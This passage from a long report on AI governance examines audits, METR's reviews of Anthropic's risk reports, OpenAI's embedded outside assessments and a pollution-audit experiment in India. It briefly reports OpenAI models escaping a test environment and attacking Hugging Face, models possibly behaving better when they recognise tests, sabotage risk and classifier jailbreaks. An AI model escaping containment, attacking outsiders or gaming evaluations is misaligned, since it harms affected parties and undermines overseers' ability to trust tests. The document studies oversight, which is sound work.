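Auditing is also slow. High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. They recommend unscheduled reviews after events such as the discovery of a new type of jailbreak, but even these take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. OpenAI went from announcing that Astra might be Critical to releasing it in less than four weeks. Companies could therefore rarely use an audit to decide whether a particular release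 should go ahead. Boards would mainly use audits to check whether the people who make those decisions have been following the rules, and whether last quarter's repairs worked.

The proposal describes a design and doesn't report results from an AI company that has tried it. It would address a gap, though. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy but doesn't say who does them or whether the board sees the results.

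### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Responsibilities inside a company can also change without outsiders being able to tell how. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as it merged safety and research under a new vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

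OpenAI denied the Financial Times story. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw the story.

Both accounts say that senior people in different teams now handle different risks. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, adds that the team's leader, who had joined from Anthropic in February, would move to studying AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts disagree on whether a preparedness team still exists as a unit, which depends partly on what counts as a team.

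Outsiders could verify that the work continued in some form, because OpenAI announced its finding about Astra on 7 August and published detailed safeguard tests in September. But they could not verify how many people still worked on preparedness, whether one group still combined the evidence from different areas, or whether that group could delay a release. Those questions matter more than the team's name because two specialist teams could each overlook, for instance, an attack that uses a model's cyber abilities to steal biological data. Dated organisation charts and the names of the people who signed the Astra assessment would settle much of the dispute, and an internal auditor would have access to both.

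### Protection for staff who object

In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The letter gave few details of those concerns. If the agreements were the reason, readers could not judge how serious the problems might be.

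Anthropic now promises staff that they can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes complaints the company could not substantiate, so managers can't hide a complaint from directors by dismissing it. Anthropic also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

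These promises leave two gaps. The reporting process covers breaches of the policy, so it may not help someone who thinks the company is following a policy that is too weak. The permission to criticise the company also doesn't cover sharing its confidential information. An employee could say publicly that a safeguard is inadequate but might be dismissed for showing anyone the test results.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

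Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They said they had worked within the norms of the time, which encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside testing organisation.

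OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, and that the decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation's findings and the rules in force at the time. Companies need to protect some information, since leaked details of their safeguards would make attacks easier. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the firings could discourage other employees from objecting, because they have to guess where the limit is. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" before the firings, but the number who would sign it now would be more informative.

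### What recorded objections are worth

When a company says that its internal reviewers raised no objections, the value of that statement depends on how likely they were to object if something was wrong. In an invented example, reviewers would object in writing to 90% of risk reports that understate a serious danger and to 30% of sound ones. If a report draws no objections, a reader who started at even odds should think there is about a 13% chance that it understates a danger. If fear or lack of time halves both rates, the chance rises to 39%, but outsiders would see the same lack of objections.

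Published objections are better evidence that the review was real. They show that someone looked for flaws and felt able to write them down, and they let readers judge the company's answer. In 2025 Anthropic published its internal stress-testing team's review of a pilot report on sabotage risk, but it hasn't promised to do this every time. Its policy requires it to share internal criticisms of a risk report with the board and the Trust but doesn't require it to publish them, so the company can choose which ones outsiders see.

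The most useful record would show what happened after each objection. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If a company has recorded dozens of objections and none delayed a release, either the objections were minor or the reviewers have little influence. One published case in which a reviewer forced a delay is better evidence than a long description of the review process.

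Open dissent on general questions is less informative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the researcher resigned in September 2026, and that important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry may be racing towards catastrophe. This is a good sign that people at Anthropic can criticise the industry without losing their jobs, but much weaker evidence that a mid-level employee would challenge a particular test result the week before a launch.

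Commercial pressure can weaken a review even if nobody tells reviewers to keep quiet. They may decide that a borderline result isn't worth disputing, or accept a retest against old attacks because a new campaign would take a month. The pressure on OpenAI was probably strong in the summer of 2026, when it was reorganising its safety work while preparing to sell shares to the public. Reporting to the board would protect auditors from a manager trying to meet a launch date, but not from directors who also want the launch. Anthropic's Trust is meant to be free of that conflict, but the company needs the Trust's approval only when its case relies heavily on marginal risk. For most risk reports, the chief executive and an officer of the company can approve the assessment over their colleagues' objections, and the Trust finds out afterwards.

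## What outside reviewers found when they checked developers' claims

In the spring of 2026, METR checked two of Anthropic's arguments that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk. Both times it agreed with the conclusion but found weak points in the reasoning. The second review, published in May, is more revealing because METR learned how Anthropic had gathered its main evidence.

In the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any important field. A model that could do research without people might speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI.

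### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its own tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to assess Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to the risk report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

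METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Eleven people initially chose the lowest answer on the form, and five did not. Anthropic sent those five direct messages, then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted that person as a no, telling METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer.

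Even the corrected result is weak evidence, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same if all 15 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-ups also corrected errors in only one direction. If some staff had misread the question and chosen the lowest answer by mistake, nobody asked them to reconsider. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong.

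METR had several smaller complaints. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and a label on the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". The sample was small, at sixteen people. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely used.

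### Gaps in the argument

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps. The first is that a model might greatly accelerate AI research without fully automating it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress could become much faster and bring the same dangers as full automation. In safety-case terms, this is an undercutting defeater, because the survey could be right about full automation and the risk could still be high.

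The second gap is that Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for every other field. It assumed that a model unable to automate AI research would also be unable to automate weapons research, for example. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison between the model and human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

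METR graded the main claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
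| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports will need to cover more | Sufficient | Yes |

METR didn't give any issue its harshest grade, "critical", which it reserves for issues severe enough to make it disagree with the report's main conclusion. But METR had reasons from outside Anthropic's report to accept that conclusion. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on public sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, although many users would have had reason to try and to publicise a success. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and would probably have graded some of the issues as critical.

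Anthropic had better evidence than it had published. In correspondence, it gave METR details of how staff used the model, results on a general capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found these helpful, but it still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

### Why weak support matters when the conclusion is right

To decide whether to trust the next risk report, readers need to know whether Anthropic's method would have given a warning if the model had been dangerous. The February conclusion can be correct without providing much evidence that the method would have done so.

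Suppose a survey like this one would clear 95% of models that can't do the work and 60% of models that can. These figures are invented, but a survey that treats a 49% chance as a no could plausibly be that weak. If a reader already thought there was only a 5% chance that the model was capable, a clear result would lower that only to about 3%. The reader would be right mainly because the model was probably well below the threshold to begin with. If a later model started at 50%, the same result would still leave a 39% chance that it can do the work, and a company used to relying on the survey might well overlook that risk.

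The outside evidence may also come too late or not at all. Months of public experience with Opus 4.6 were not available when Anthropic first released it, and METR says it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence presented there. Some models never get a public record. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company plans to use only internally. The only evidence about a model like that is the developer's own and whatever the developer lets outsiders see.

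### How METR carried out the review

METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the risk report. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from the company's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff on a shared Slack channel. It also used material from its previous review, including the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

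METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. On 27 April, just over seven weeks after the review began, METR sent two finished versions, one assessing the risk report as it stood and the other taking account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

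Anthropic was expected to make two corrections to its risk report. It would state that one survey participant had never directly answered the question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, because the original wording slightly overstated the survey's findings. METR's updated review therefore reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the original review lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. METR published both reviews and recommends the original. Someone who read only the update would have to turn to its appendix to learn that the risk report had misstated its main evidence. The corrections didn't address the larger problems, so METR concludes in both reviews that the risk report does not adequately support its conclusion.

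METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic could also veto publication altogether, a power that METR wants to remove from future agreements. A veto makes published reviews less informative, since a company could block the worst ones. Anthropic let a critical review appear, which is some evidence that it wasn't using the veto that way. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared.

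### The review of sabotage risk

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the 11 February version of a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or otherwise act against its developers' intentions. METR agreed that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

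METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and there might be more of the same kind that nobody had found. As in May, METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use, this time for weeks, without a major incident.

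METR read the five passages that were redacted from the public version of the sabotage report. It had similar access in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the same subject and saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from alignment tests (METR, 2025).

Anthropic also revised its report in response to the March review. It sent METR the revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too, expecting Anthropic to update the public report's content to match. METR again published both reviews and recommended the one of the original text. In both cases, outside review led Anthropic to plan corrections to a document it had already published. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so neither review could affect the decision to release it.

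### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has to commission an external review only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Otherwise, the company or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one. When the August report came out, Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for a review.

One section of Anthropic's Risk Report got an outside review, on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review didn't cover the report's sections on misaligned models or on chemical and biological weapons.

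The disagreement was about a number close to two. Under the July 2026 policy, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

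Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) reports that the company expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate there was slightly under two, and it thought the true figure was probably even lower, but it said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

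METR was right to object to the wording. The same day, it published its own estimate for October in a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises that estimate as also about two, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, nobody could say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two, but readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic could.

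The number also affects how much outside checking the policy requires, because the promised external review depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which Anthropic itself decides. Anthropic let METR conduct a review without conceding that the threshold had been crossed. In a filing for its planned share sale that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version, thought Anthropic had already met it.

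METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

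Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to develop AI faster would help competitors and might add to the danger. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't see it. They know what kind of evidence is missing and how METR interpreted it, but otherwise have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still better than in August, when they had only Anthropic's word.

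### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (October 2026) reported that a three-week outside review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since agreed to a broader programme, announcing on 16 November that four organisations would carry out "embedded assessments", in which outside staff work with its internal systems and records.

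The case for outside testers working inside a company became stronger after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in the summer. Outside testers had usually received the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, a tester who has only the finished model can't find out whether monitoring covers every internal use of it.

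OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors. Their subjects and the main terms are as follows:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
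| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What a model's internal activity reveals about problems in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests pick up behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site, with a public report on released models only |

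OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring. The Goodfire project is the least like an external review, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the project looks much like contract work, but still welcomes it.

Apollo Research's project is the closest to checking a safety case. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be detectable in the models' reasoning. A bad answer to any of them would undermine the claim that OpenAI's unreleased models are under control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the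 conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings.

### The terms of the assessments

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms an assessor has accepted. From early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

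OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace, but Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules for the whole programme also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. It is unclear how independent an assessor can be under these terms, and the company's right to approve the people who examine it is an obvious weak point.

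Transluce takes disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives or the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so its directors will be able to check management's account against Transluce's.

The public will see less, because OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say so if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models, which may be the most serious restriction. One of the main arguments for embedded assessment was that dangers can appear in models long before their release. If Transluce finds one in an internal-only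 model, it can tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo has accepted a different restriction. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of its own. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

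Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It harms the public record less if the assessor then reports both the original flaw and the repair, as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

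### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says the access it has negotiated is not comparable to that. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls well short of the promise.

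Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo can talk to employees, but it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

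OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two have not finalised the details.

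Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, and considers the assessors well chosen, but agrees that it doesn't meet the commitment Altman made in September. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different set of commitments, made under what it calls the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's. Mowshowitz worries that the company is backing away from the September commitment.

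The assessors will see training records and raw reasoning that outsiders have rarely seen, which should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook or understate problems in the areas they cover. But the company still chooses those areas and decides which further requests to grant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

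The survey at Anthropic suggests why conversations with staff are worth pushing for. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the 16 participants had never answered the question. Otherwise, METR would have had only a summary in which nobody thought the model met the threshold. An assessor who could speak freely to the participants, or read the messages Anthropic exchanged with the five it followed up with, would not have had to rely on the company for this information.

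## What makes an outside audit trustworthy

In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. There have been very few audits in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first, and places it at the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance.

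The value of an audit's verdict depends on what the auditors could see, who chose and paid them, and whether they had the skill to recognise a problem. It also depends on the standard they applied, their freedom to publish a bad result, and whether the system has changed since. A serious weakness in one of these can cancel out strength in the others. For example, a skilled and independent team's test of a classifier doesn't show how well a later version works.

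### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer commits in its policy to retest a classifier after any serious jailbreak, and outsiders then find such a jailbreak. Auditors who test the model would attack the repaired classifier themselves. Auditors who check compliance would look for the date of the retest, its results and the name of whoever approved them. Auditors who judge adequacy would ask whether one retest is enough, given the harm at stake.

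In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect compliance reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. Anthropic has promised to commission such a review about once a year. Research in other industries has found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell reviewers about lapses they have kept from senior managers. But staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a product going on sale.

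Vague promises are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. No reviewer could find a breach of that sentence, because the company complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies state under what conditions they will consult experts, and that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check. The list would be worth publishing, because it would help readers tell how many of the promises a company kept were specific enough to check.

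A compliance reviewer can use the standard the company wrote, but auditors who judge whether a framework is adequate have much less to work with. Brundage and colleagues say there is no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that is detailed enough to use. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a framework is good enough, without either making a mistake.

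### Four levels of assurance

To help readers judge how far to trust an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the higher levels, auditors see more and take less on the company's word. The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Length | What the auditors see | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its classifiers on or off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
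| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
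| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident computing records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its other documents. It can't show whether staff follow those documents. AAL-2 auditors can check this, at least in the areas they examine, because they interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. They could also catch a company that had reported only its most favourable results. Neither level is likely to expose deliberate fraud. AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume that a well-resourced company is trying hard to cheat, as one government might assume about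 another's companies under a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They described AAL-1 as the best existing practice at the end of 2025 and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. OpenAI's embedded assessments have some features of AAL-2, such as access to safety case documents and, for one assessor, four months of work. But they probably fall short of AAL-2 because each assessor has one narrow subject, while AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices.

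A wide scope matters because auditors can be right about everything they examined and still mislead readers about the company. They may test the best-guarded product and miss a riskier version made for one customer. Engineers may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A well-guarded public product gives little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research system.

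### Why the top two levels are out of reach

AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors need to know that nobody has left anything out. That is very hard to establish, since one employee could switch off a safeguard or carry out a model's weights on a USB stick. Accounting for all of a company's computing power and investigating any unexplained use would at least limit the size of a hidden training run. Paying whistleblowers who reveal something the auditors should have seen could also help.

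The information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors have long had this problem. Zero-knowledge proofs might solve it by letting a company prove a fact about its data without revealing the data, but they need far too much computing for a frontier model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried running tests inside sealed hardware so that neither side sees the other's secrets. By January 2026 they had done this only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

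The auditors would then have to keep monitoring, because even complete information could be out of date within hours. Inspectors who work permanently inside American nuclear plants and the largest banks do something similar, and AI companies could copy that arrangement without new technology. Automatically detecting every important change to a model, its settings and its hardware would require research. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they were uncertain about both dates.

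### A repaired classifier at each level

Suppose volunteers find a universal jailbreak for a company's biology classifier. Engineers repair the classifier, and the company claims that a skilled attacker would now need at least 100 hours on average to find another such jailbreak. It then brings in auditors.

At AAL-1, four experts attack the repaired classifier for three weeks, about 400 hours altogether, and find nothing. If a universal jailbreak took only 100 hours to find, they would have had less than a 2% chance of finding nothing. So even the lowest level can provide good evidence for the claim, provided real attackers are no better than these four. But the auditors take the company's word that customers get the version they attacked and that the same classifier protects its other products.

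AAL-2 auditors would check that the tested version matches the one on sale. They would also read the logs of the company's own retests, because an earlier failure could outweigh a pass. In the earlier illustration, a flawed system passed each round 20% of the time and a sound one 90%. If a reader initially puts the chance of a flaw at 50%, one pass lowers it to 18%. But if the logs show that the classifier failed the previous round and engineers changed nothing important in between, the chance is 64%. The auditors could still miss an old classifier running in a product they didn't sample.

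At AAL-3, auditors would see every product and receive an alert if someone relaxed the classifier's threshold for blocking. At AAL-4, they could also use hardware records to check whether anyone was secretly running an unguarded copy of the model.

For this claim, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 seems the most valuable. A company is more likely to leave a failed round of testing out of its summary, or forget about an old product, than to hide an unguarded model from its auditors. The top levels matter when a hidden model could do so much damage that even a small chance of fraud is unacceptable.

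### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

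The system already had many of the protections that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to be qualified and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

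The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
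- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they would look plausible. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

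Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

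The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since auditors working under the new rules reported much more pollution once the bonus began. They also caution that the results might not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

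### How far the result applies to AI

The failure of the old rules is probably the finding that applies best to AI audits. Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not produce honest audits while clients could choose more lenient auditors. An AI audit scheme that relied only on accreditation and cooling-off periods would have the same weakness.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence about which works. Payment is only part of the problem, though, because auditors also depend on companies for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment but still needs OpenAI's permission to see anything. An auditor who expects to need that permission again next year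 has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays. Removing that reason would require a right of access that the company can't withdraw, which would probably have to be set by law.

Random assignment would be harder because it requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and each visit took about a day. An auditor may need months to understand an AI developer's systems, and few are qualified to do so. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

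Back-checks would be the hardest to reproduce in AI audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and a large difference shows something is wrong. Nobody can measure a safety framework's adequacy that way. But another team could check parts of an AI audit, for example by rerunning a random sample of the auditors' tests or verifying their account of who approved a release. An oversight body could also plant a known flaw in a copy of a system and see whether the auditors report it, which would test their skill as well as their honesty.

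An auditor's skill matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat. The pollution auditors could have found the truth by taking the readings, so better incentives solved most of the problem. A completely honest AI auditor can still miss a dangerous ability because nobody knows how to bring it out. Fixing the incentives would remove one source of false reassurance, but auditors could still miss abilities in this way.

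The regulator's penalties also explain much of the Gujarat result. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the largest AI companies. If a bad audit leads to nothing worse, developers may behave less like the dirtiest plants and more like those slightly over the pollution limit, which had little reason to change.

### What developers say about test design

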